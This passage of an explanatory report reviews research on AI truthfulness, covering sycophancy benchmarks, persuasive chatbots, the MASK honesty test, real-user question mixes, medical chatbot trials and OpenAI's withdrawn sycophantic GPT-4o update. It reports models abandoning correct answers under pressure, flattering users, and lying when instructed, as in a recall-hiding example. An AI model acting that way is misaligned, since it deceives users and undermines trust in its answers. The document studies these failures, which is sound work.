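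The researchers then challenged the answers without giving any reason or alternative. Llama-3.1 8B gave up 38.6% of the answers it knew, Mistral 7B gave up 10.7%, and Gemma-2 9B gave up 0.8%. This large difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models, since the three are about the same size and the rates cover only answers they knew. These are small open models, however, so we can't infer from the rates how often a current commercial assistant would give in.

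Llama changed 32.8% of its answers when a user stated a wrong opinion, and an empty challenge did at least as much damage. Mistral and Gemma resisted empty challenges better than stated opinions. A model's resistance to one kind of pressure therefore does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

### Repeated contradiction

All three models gave up more known answers when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Other benchmarks extend this pressure. According to *SPINE* (2026), an earlier benchmark called SYCON-Bench uses five-turn conversations built around several persuasive strategies that its designers chose beforehand. SPINE continues for up to 25 turns and generates each challenge in response to the model's last reply. Such tailored challenges are closer to how a determined person argues, because a scripted objection may miss the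 weak point in what the model has just written.

The length of the test matters because two models can react identically to the first challenge and very differently to later ones. Suppose two models each abandon 5% of their right answers after one challenge. The first model then abandons, on average, 5% of its remaining right answers in each later round. In the second, only the original 5% were vulnerable to challenge, so the model keeps the rest however many rounds follow.

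| Challenges | Right answers kept, constant risk | Right answers kept, a few shaky answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 25 | 28% | 95% |

A single challenge can't tell these models apart, and an ordinary short-answer test even less so.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also fail in an odd way under longer pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested such models over eight adversarial turns on multiple-choice questions. In models that reason well, the most common failure was that the written reasoning stayed correct throughout and reached the right option, but the model then gave the user a wrong one. To a user who sees only the final answer, the model appears to have changed its mind.

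### False arguments

A user may also get a model to abandon a correct answer by giving bad reasons. *Not One Belief* cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against an invalid argument.

A user's false argument may matter less than the answer it proposes. *Not One Belief* reports that when a user proposes another answer to a short factual question, the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect. If so, a user who says that the prize went to Smith misleads the model nearly as much as one who invents a detailed story about Smith's career. An experiment that tests elaborate false arguments might therefore mainly measure the effect of naming an answer.

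*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) makes a related criticism of sycophancy benchmarks. It audits SycEval, which uses scripted objections at four levels of strength, and argues that such tests each fix the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer. Because no benchmark varies these choices, none can show how much each one affects the measured sycophancy. The paper also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making an assertion. This is a good reason not to compare, for example, Laban and colleagues' 46% with Llama's 38.6% as if they came from the same test.

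### How pressure can reverse a ranking

Even a moderate difference in resistance can outweigh a large difference in short-answer accuracy. Here are two invented models, each of which faces an objection after every answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers at first | 90% | 80% |
| Share of right answers abandoned | 30% | 5% |
| Right answers at the end | 63% | 76% |

Model A scores ten points higher than Model B on the short-answer test but 13 points lower after the objections. Both models change their answers at rates well within the range that *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found when users expressed doubt without giving a reason.

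The calculation leaves out changes from wrong to right. If a model starts with a share *r* of right answers, abandons a share *b* of those, and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, its final accuracy is

*r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*c*.

In this example, such corrections could not restore the original order. Only 10% of Model A's answers were wrong, so even correcting all of them would bring it to 73%, still below Model B's uncorrected 76%.

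The assumption that users object to every answer matters more. If they object to a share *q* of answers, whether right or wrong, and we again leave corrections out of the calculation, Model A ends with 90 − 27*q* percent of its answers right and Model B with 80 − 4*q* percent. Model A stays ahead if users object to less than about 43 percent of answers. It might therefore be the better choice for people who look up facts and move on but the worse one for people who like to argue, even though its short-answer score is the same for both.

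### Correction or capitulation?

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user objects. If the user quotes an official page that says the weekly asylum payment has risen, a model that keeps giving the old rate is not being truthful. A test that contains only false objections would still give full marks to a model that never changes its answer.

A user's doubt can be evidence that an answer is wrong, even if the user gives no reason, because people are probably more likely to question wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and users question 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they question six wrong ones and nine right ones, so a questioned answer has a 60% chance of being right, down from 90%. The model should become less confident and check its work if it can, but it should not switch to another answer just because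 the user questioned the first. In an experiment that challenges every answer, the challenge carries no information about whether the answer is right, so a model that switches is either giving in to pressure or was unsure from the start.

Researchers have several ways to tell whether a model that changes its answer is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* defines sycophancy as capitulation without new evidence, so a test should apply pressure without giving the model a good reason to change its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* limits the test to questions the model knows the answer to, which removes most cases where it was guessing. *Not One Belief* counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish a model that corrects its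 mistakes from one that abandons correct answers.

If a model's written reasoning still supports the right option when its final answer changes, the user's objection has probably not changed its assessment of the options. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research that found a similar pattern inside a model, where a late stage of processing overrode a correct answer represented at earlier stages.

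Recording only whether the model changed its answer also loses information about tone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that a model that apologises but keeps its answer is counted as having held its position. A reader might well take the apology as an admission that the answer was wrong.

A fair test would need to challenge right answers without giving evidence and wrong answers with good evidence. It could do both for each question, and give one point for keeping the right answer and one for changing the wrong answer. A model that never changes its answer and a model that always does would each get half the points.

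### Chatbots that try to persuade people

In all of these experiments, the user tries to change the model's answer, but truthfulness can also suffer when the model tries to change the user's mind. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, about six per participant.

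Post-training, meaning further training after a model has learned from its initial text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting increased it by as much as 27%. The effective methods got models to use more information strategically, but wherever they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

The prompting result is the most relevant to short-answer benchmarks because a prompt changes a model's instructions but not its weights. The model keeps the same stored knowledge and published SimpleQA score, yet its claims became less accurate when the prompt made it more persuasive. A single short-answer score can't predict the model's accuracy both with and without such a prompt, even if it ranks the 19 models well under any one prompt. Post-training changes the weights, so it might also lower a model's short-answer score.

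The loss of accuracy may be another case of the facts exhaustion that Zhao and colleagues found in long biographies, since a model needs many facts to support its case. Making many claims may also be what persuades people. If so, a developer who rewards persuasion would encourage the model to keep adding them.

A newer study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), suggests that this trade-off may be weakening. The chatbot it tested made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and 95.7% of its claims scored above the study's threshold for accuracy. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the study tested a single model at a single time. The study also didn't compare more and less persuasive versions of that model, so a less persuasive version might have been even more accurate.

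Even when a high share of a chatbot's claims are accurate, it can make many inaccurate ones if it makes enough claims. If 4.3% of its claims fall below the accuracy threshold, it produces as many inaccurate claims as a chatbot that makes a third as many claims and has a failure rate of about 13%.

### Instructions that reward a false statement

A model may also say something false because the company that deploys it, or the user, wants it to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by treating a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief and counting a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. This partly avoids the problem that made Lin and colleagues leave honesty aside, which was that nobody can directly observe what a model believes.

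To see how this differs from truthfulness, suppose that a manufacturer has recalled a heater, and its customer-service chatbot has instructions to protect sales. These are the possible results:

| Answer to a neutral question | Answer to a customer | Accurate belief? | Honest? | Truthful to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Recalled | yes | yes | yes |
| Recalled | Not recalled | yes | no | no |
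| Not recalled | Not recalled | no | yes | no |
| Not recalled | Recalled | no | no | yes |

A short-answer benchmark includes only the neutral question, so the chatbot in the second row would get full marks, even though it has the correct information about the recall and hides it from the customer. A test that checked only the answer given to the customer would score that chatbot as badly as the misinformed one in the third row, although better information would help only the misinformed one.

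*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as a set of more than 1,500 hand-checked examples that apply six kinds of pressure. Some examples give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others ask it to invent statistics, produce disinformation or continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. One kind is particularly relevant to long conversations because it tests whether a model will repeat and defend a falsehood it stated earlier.

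Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Most of the leading models did well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure.

Some of MASK's situations are more serious than others. A customer who hears that a recalled heater is safe has been deceived, but a user who asks for the next paragraph of a false article may know that it is false. A low score could therefore reflect a willingness to write false text on request, a willingness to deceive the person in the conversation, or both. Both are worth measuring, but a company choosing a customer-service chatbot would care much more about deception.

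Newer models have scored much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty score of 95.4% for that model, the same as the best earlier Claude models. The model scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with about 46% for the best earlier model. The score on short questions therefore rose by about 24 points without any gain in honesty under pressure, although the honesty score was already so high that it had little room to rise.

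Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 shared the earlier record on MASK. In HalluHard, Haiku's average hallucination rate was 79.5%, compared with 60.0% for Opus without search. By these measures, the smaller model was just as unlikely to contradict its own beliefs under pressure, but a larger share of its claims was unsupported.

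## How do real users' questions differ from benchmark questions?

Researchers and annotators wrote the questions in TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, but a deployed assistant has to answer whatever people send it. If people send a different mix of questions, the model's accuracy in the product can differ from its benchmark score, even if it answers each kind of question as well as it did in testing.

### What people ask

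In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and requests for information and requests for writing made up about 24% each.

The study counts a request as seeking information if the answer should be the same for every user, and as seeking guidance if it should depend on the user. A runner who asks for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan to suit her fitness is seeking guidance. Only the first request could go into a short-answer benchmark, and even that would be ineligible for SimpleQA because the organisers can change the times.

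The 24% figure roughly estimates the share of requests that have one checkable answer. It includes recipes and shopping advice, where many answers would be acceptable, but leaves out calculations (3% of messages) and tutoring (10%), which often have one right answer.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by purpose. In 49% the user wanted information or advice, in 40% they wanted the model to produce something, and in 11% they were only expressing a thought or feeling. In about two thirds of the writing requests, the user supplied text for the model to work on, for instance by editing or translating it. A model can fail at this by changing what the text says, which neither TruthfulQA nor SimpleQA tests for.

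Real requests also vary more in length. TruthfulQA's questions have a median of nine words. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million conversations from 2023, and found that query length ranged from 3 words at the 10th percentile to 156 at the 95th.

Some short messages make sense only in light of earlier ones. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of "10 more", sent after a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. Unlike SimpleQA's annotators, real users don't have to remove ambiguity from their questions.

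The mix of requests also varies by product and over time. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. In a year, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

### Truthfulness as a weighted average

Suppose a product's traffic consists of *n* kinds of question. If kind *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the traffic, and the model answers a share *t<sub>i</sub>* of those questions truthfully, then its overall truthfulness is

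*T* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub>*,

where the shares add up to 1. The table applies this to one invented model and two invented mixtures of traffic. A question with a false premise takes something untrue for granted, such as which year a bridge collapsed when it is still standing.

| Kind of question | Truthful answers | Share of traffic, mostly plain | Share of traffic, many false premises |
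|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 95% | 65% |
| Common misconception | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| False premise | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| **Overall truthfulness** | | **93%** | **77%** |

This model would score 60% on a benchmark of misconceptions, which is 33 points too low for the first product and 17 points too low for the second. It would score 95% on a benchmark of plain questions, which is about right for the first product but 18 points too high for the second. If misconceptions stay at 5% of traffic and false premises rise above about 60%, the misconceptions score becomes an overestimate.

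The formula also shows how much a benchmark improvement would help users. If training raises truthfulness on misconceptions from 60% to 90%, each product improves by only 1.5 points. The same 30-point gain on false premises would improve the second product by 9 points and would not change the first.

The formula is hard to apply to a real product. The success rate for each kind has to come from typical questions of that kind, but benchmark designers often choose unusually hard ones, as TruthfulQA's did. The share of each kind is also hard to find. For example, Chatterji and colleagues' classifier has 24 categories, from translation to cooking, none of which records whether a question rests on a false premise.

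### Benchmarks built from real conversations

Several research groups have built benchmarks from chat logs to get closer to real use. Their error rates, measured on models from 2023 and 2024, are out of date, but how they selected questions still matters because each selection changed the mix of questions.

Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) built *HaluEval-Wild* from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. To find difficult queries, they trained a classifier on examples that had drawn replies such as "I'm sorry, but", and it picked out 8,067. They sorted these into five types and kept 100 of each, using only queries on which Alpaca, an early and weak model, hallucinated.

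GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on 18.6% of the resulting 500 queries, GPT-3.5 Turbo on 35.5% and Alpaca on 99.2%. A reply counted as hallucinated if it conflicted with a reference answer, unless the model admitted that it couldn't do what the user asked. The filter had removed every query that a weak model could handle, which produced Alpaca's score and affected the others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark may not reflect everyday use.

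Their average also weights the five types of query equally, whatever their shares of real traffic. GPT-4 Turbo's hallucination rate ranged from 9% on requests involving images, sound or video to 33% on complex reasoning, so a different mix of these types could have produced any average between those two figures.

For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took only the topics from real conversations. (This is a different Zhao from the lead author of the response-length study.) They extracted 7,919 names of people, products, places and other things from WildChat, a log of about a million conversations that users had agreed to make public. They asked 15 models to write a paragraph about each and checked the claims against web pages using FActScore's method.

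More than half of the names (52%) had no Wikipedia page, and the models were consistently less accurate on those. FActScore could not have revealed this because its biographies covered only people with Wikipedia pages. The reference pages supported 92.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 78.6% of those by Llama-3 8B, a small open model. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 93.4%, but that figure excludes the 27% of names it declined to write about. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led when Zhao and colleagues counted a paragraph as right only if every claim had support and counted refusals as failures.

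Names with more than one meaning or no usable web pages were removed to make checking reliable, so the remaining names were probably easier than the original set. A real user might well ask about a removed name, such as a common surname or a small local business. The request for a paragraph is also artificial, since someone who mentions GraphQL, a programming tool on the list, probably wants help with code rather than a description of the tool.

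Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthenHallu, from both real users' questions and the answers those users received. It has 400 conversations from the 2023 log, each with two questions. People read all 800 answers and found hallucinations in 31.4% of them overall and in 60.0% of the answers about maths and numbers.

AuthenHallu's definition of hallucination is broader than untruthfulness. It counted 85 of the 251 hallucinated answers as hallucinations because they conflicted with the user's request. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model explained what amphetamine is. TruthfulQA would count such a reply as truthful if everything in it was correct. Only 157 answers, or about 20% of the 800, contradicted known facts.

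The errors were also concentrated in certain conversations. At least one of the two answers was hallucinated in 41% of conversations, compared with about 53% if errors had been independent. Both answers were hallucinated in 88 conversations, more than twice the 39 expected under independence. Some topics were harder than others, and a mistake in the first answer may sometimes have led to one in the second.

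Even AuthenHallu is far from a random sample. Ren and colleagues started with a million conversations and kept only those in English with exactly two questions and no redacted names. They also excluded groups of conversations about stories or code, which are hard to grade, then chose the most typical conversations from each remaining group, leaving 400. Agreement between the three annotators was only moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single person annotated the second 200 conversations.

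### Questions with a false premise

The 40% for false premises in the invented example would matter a lot if it were realistic. HaluEval-Wild has a category for faulty queries, which covers false statements, nonsense, ambiguous requests and problems with no solution. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated on 12% of these and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22%. Six of the nine models in the study hallucinated less in this category than in any other.

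That may be too reassuring. A model can easily detect a meaningless string of characters, and it gets full credit for responding that it can't help. A plausible question with the wrong year or person is harder to detect. In HalluHard too, models abstained more often when asked about invented things than about obscure real ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) tests for false premises with AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. The thinking version of GPT-5 recognised 53% of them, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3. The share of truthful answers was probably higher than 53%, because a model that picks one reading of an ambiguous question can still say something true.

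The same card reports a much larger gain on one false premise, that the user has attached an image. OpenAI asked the models questions about charts and removed the charts. Its graders classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, but only 9% of those from GPT-5's thinking version. OpenAI had trained that model for such cases, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete requests with missing content. Performance on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of faulty questions, rose by nine points. An evaluator who tested only missing images would have badly overestimated the overall improvement.

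### When the user is part of the result

In the calculation so far, each question was fixed. But people choose what to tell a model and which parts of its reply to use, and a model that handles a problem well by itself may do much worse when an ordinary person has to describe the problem.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant then chose a response and named the conditions they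 had considered.

The models did well when they received the full scenario directly. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

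The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants with a chatbot. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time on average. Participants with a chatbot chose it less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss happened because participants didn't give the models all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. In nine of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. A chatbot told only about a headache can give a reasonable and truthful reply that misses a dangerous cause. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, a skill that short-answer benchmarks don't measure.

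When a conversation mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half of the participants went on to name one in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

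The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Comparing the models alone with the participants is somewhat unfair to the participants. Doctors had written the scenarios and included the important details. A model could also list several conditions in its answer, so it had more chances to name a relevant one than a person who named one or two. The participants were only imagining the illness, and someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to. These differences could explain some of the gap between the models and the participants, but not why people with a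 chatbot did worse than the control group without one.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from a medical exam benchmark. Models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

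That last result is a reason for caution about HalluHard and other benchmarks that use a language model to play the user, because a simulated user probably describes a problem more completely and reads the reply more carefully than many people do.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so its percentages describe the models available then. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms or put its most important suggestion first, but a higher exam score would not show that it does either.

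### Open and closed health questions

A model may also answer differently depending on how open-ended the question is. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, of five chatbots' answers to questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers collected the 250 answers in February 2025. Closed prompts often had one correct answer, while open prompts typically asked for a list.

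The audit called an answer problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone to ineffective treatment or harm. It rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. Open prompts produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. If there were equal numbers of open and closed prompts, 32% of the answers to open prompts were highly problematic, compared with about 8% of the answers to closed prompts.

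Longer answers alone could produce this large difference. Suppose every item of health advice has an 8% chance of being highly problematic. A list of five independent items would then have a 34% chance of containing at least one such item. The chatbots may have given more advice on the open prompts, not less reliable advice. Whatever the cause, a test of only closed questions would have missed most of the worst answers.

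The researchers wrote their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they caution, according to BMJ Group, that this may have overstated the problem. Draelos and colleagues found lower figures when they studied patients' own requests for advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that the share of problematic answers in their study ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The two studies may not define "problematic" in the same way, so the difference is only suggestive.

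Newer products still make mistakes on ordinary health questions. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* examined 11 answers about a wrist cartilage injury from each of four chatbots. Four answers from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash contained something inaccurate or misleading, but none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity did. None of the 44 answers contained potentially harmful advice. The study covered only one injury, so it is weak evidence of which chatbot is most accurate in general.

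### How developers test on their own traffic

A developer can avoid guessing the mixture of questions by sampling its own users' conversations. Each step in doing so can bias the result.

Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and then took one message from each, so a message in a long conversation was less likely to be selected than one in a short conversation. A developer that measured truthfulness this way would probably overestimate it, because later replies were less reliable in most of HalluHard's subject areas. The study also left out business accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. People who opt out may well ask about more sensitive matters.

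The developer then has to protect users' privacy. In Chatterji and colleagues' pipeline, a program removed personal information before a language model classified the messages, and no researcher read them. This works well for sorting messages by topic, but it can damage a test of truthfulness, because a question about a named person may become unanswerable once the name is gone. If the developer throws such questions out, the test becomes easier, because questions about little-known people are among those that models answer worst. In WildHallucinations, most of the models were less accurate about people than about places or computing.

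OpenAI compared GPT-5 with earlier models on prompts that it called representative of ChatGPT conversations, and reported that GPT-5 made fewer factual errors. To grade the answers, a language model with web access extracted the claims from each one and checked them for major and minor errors. OpenAI reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one major error. On the second measure, one major error counts against an answer no matter how long it is.

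People then independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it on 75%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since a program can search the web for every claim, whereas people can get bored and miss things. But because people assessed only extracted claims, the check could not reveal errors in anything the grader skipped.

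As with the graders of long texts, an agreement rate of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false, and the grader's mistakes would usually shrink the measured difference between two models. These mistakes could also exaggerate an improvement if the grader and the new model get the same facts wrong, which is a particular risk when the same company makes both.

Developers can run these tests on a fixed set of prompts or on live traffic. OpenAI did both for sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response, GPT-5's main model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early live tests on random samples of responses, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, so the fixed set gave a good idea of the size of the change. But OpenAI had used sycophancy scores on similar conversations as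 a reward in training. A fixed set might predict live results less well for a behaviour that the developer had not trained on in this way.

Another method is to collect conversations in which users flagged an answer as wrong, and see whether a new model does better. This concentrates effort on failures that bothered users, but it can make a model look improved when nothing has changed. Suppose a model gets half of 100 hard questions wrong and 2% of 900 easy ones. If users flag all 68 errors, the model's error rate on the flagged set is 100%. If the developer puts the same 68 questions to the same model again, and each attempt is independent, it will get only about 25 of them wrong, so its error rate will appear to have fallen by 63%.

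To avoid this, the developer should compare the new model with fresh answers from the old one. Even then, a new model that is equally truthful overall but has different weak points will score higher, because the set consists mostly of the old model's weak points. Models that were not used to select SimpleQA's questions have the same kind of advantage over GPT-4.

Users also flag only the errors they notice, and some flag correct answers. The participants in the medical experiment could hardly tell the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones, so they would have flagged few of the bad ones. Flagged conversations are therefore likely to underrepresent errors about subjects that users know little about, which are the errors most likely to mislead them.

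Outsiders can check very little of this. In describing its factuality test, OpenAI calls the prompts representative but does not explain how it chose them, and it can't simply publish them for privacy reasons. Outside researchers can't tell whether the sample left out difficult conversations or whether the grader was more lenient with one model than another.

Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifiers with human judgement on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and released their classifications of 100,000 WildChat messages. A developer could do the same with its truthfulness grader. Outsiders could then measure how often the grader is wrong, but they would still have to rely on the developer's account of what its users ask.

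## What changes when a model is put into a product?

Outsiders can't see what a company's users ask, but they can use its product and check the answers. This tests the language model together with the instructions, tools and settings that the developer has added and usually keeps changing after release. Benchmark scores mostly describe the model without these additions, so a score could be misleading about the product even if users asked exactly the questions in the benchmark.

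| Addition | How it can make answers more truthful | How it can make them less truthful |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model to admit uncertainty | Tells the model to persuade or to protect sales |
| Choice of model for each request | Sends hard questions to a stronger model | Sends questions to a cheaper model than the one with the published score |
| Web search | Supplies facts the model never learned | Supplies false or outdated pages |
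| Memory of earlier chats | Supplies relevant facts about the user | Reveals what the user would like to hear |
| Length and tone settings | Remove shaky details | Remove or soften corrections |
| Later updates | Add knowledge and fix faults | Change behaviour that earlier tests had measured |

Researchers have measured the effects of instructions, tone and search. There is much less evidence about memory and the choice of model.

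### Asking for short answers

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Even a short instruction can change a model's answers a good deal. With Epoch AI's "guessing game" instruction, for example, models almost stopped declining to answer SimpleQA questions.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested a more ordinary instruction by putting the same questions to 17 models under neutral system prompts and under prompts such as "Answer the question briefly". Some questions came from satirical websites and misleading forum posts, so a good answer had to reject the question's premise. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. The paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement between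 the Italian and French leaders.

Asking for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave too little room to reject a false claim properly. For example, a model needs a sentence or two to explain that the plan doesn't exist, whereas it can name Italy in one word.

The same setting for answer length could make a product more truthful for one kind of request and less truthful for another. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's biographies became less accurate as they got longer. A shorter biography can leave out the facts the model is most likely to get wrong, but a shorter answer to a misleading question may leave out the correction. SimpleQA probably wouldn't detect this harm, because its questions don't rest on false premises and can be answered in a few words.

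### Training a model to be warm

Many developers want their chatbots to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth affects factual accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

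The original and warm versions of each model answered the same questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (trivia), MedQA (medical exams), and a part of MASK that tests whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. The original models had error rates of 4–35%, depending on the task.

| Questions | Increase in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
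| MASK (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

The overall increase was 7.43 points after controlling for the model and the task. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and context.

Any further training might raise a model's error rate, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Answer length also explains little of the warm models' increase in errors. They wrote somewhat shorter answers, and shorter answers were slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase from 7.43 points to 6.99.

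The warm models did worst when users seemed vulnerable or mistaken. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they are right.

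Asking a model to be warm in its system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm, but it still reduced accuracy by up to 14 points in one Qwen model and 12 points in a large Llama model when users stated wrong beliefs.

TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which both ask short questions, revealed the damage from warmth training. Scores on MMLU and a test of mathematical reasoning barely changed, except that the smallest model got worse on MMLU, so a developer that checked only those two tests would conclude that the new tone was harmless. Short questions were good enough in this case, as long as someone repeated the test after the training, because the original model's score would have been too optimistic for the warmer model.

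Commercial developers may avoid some of this loss by rewarding accuracy and warmth together. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if users rarely share their feelings when asking factual questions. But they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to use simple training methods like theirs.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A change in a model's behaviour can get through a large developer's tests, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm,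 and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

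Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests of areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users who had the old one. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well.

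None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The A/B test couldn't make up for this, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. If users reward agreement, a more sycophantic model will look like an improvement in both training and testing.

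OpenAI published no figures on how much more sycophantic the model became or on whether it made more factual errors. Its SimpleQA score might not have changed, since the questions contain no opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that some factual tests might have revealed a problem, but they used a different training method.

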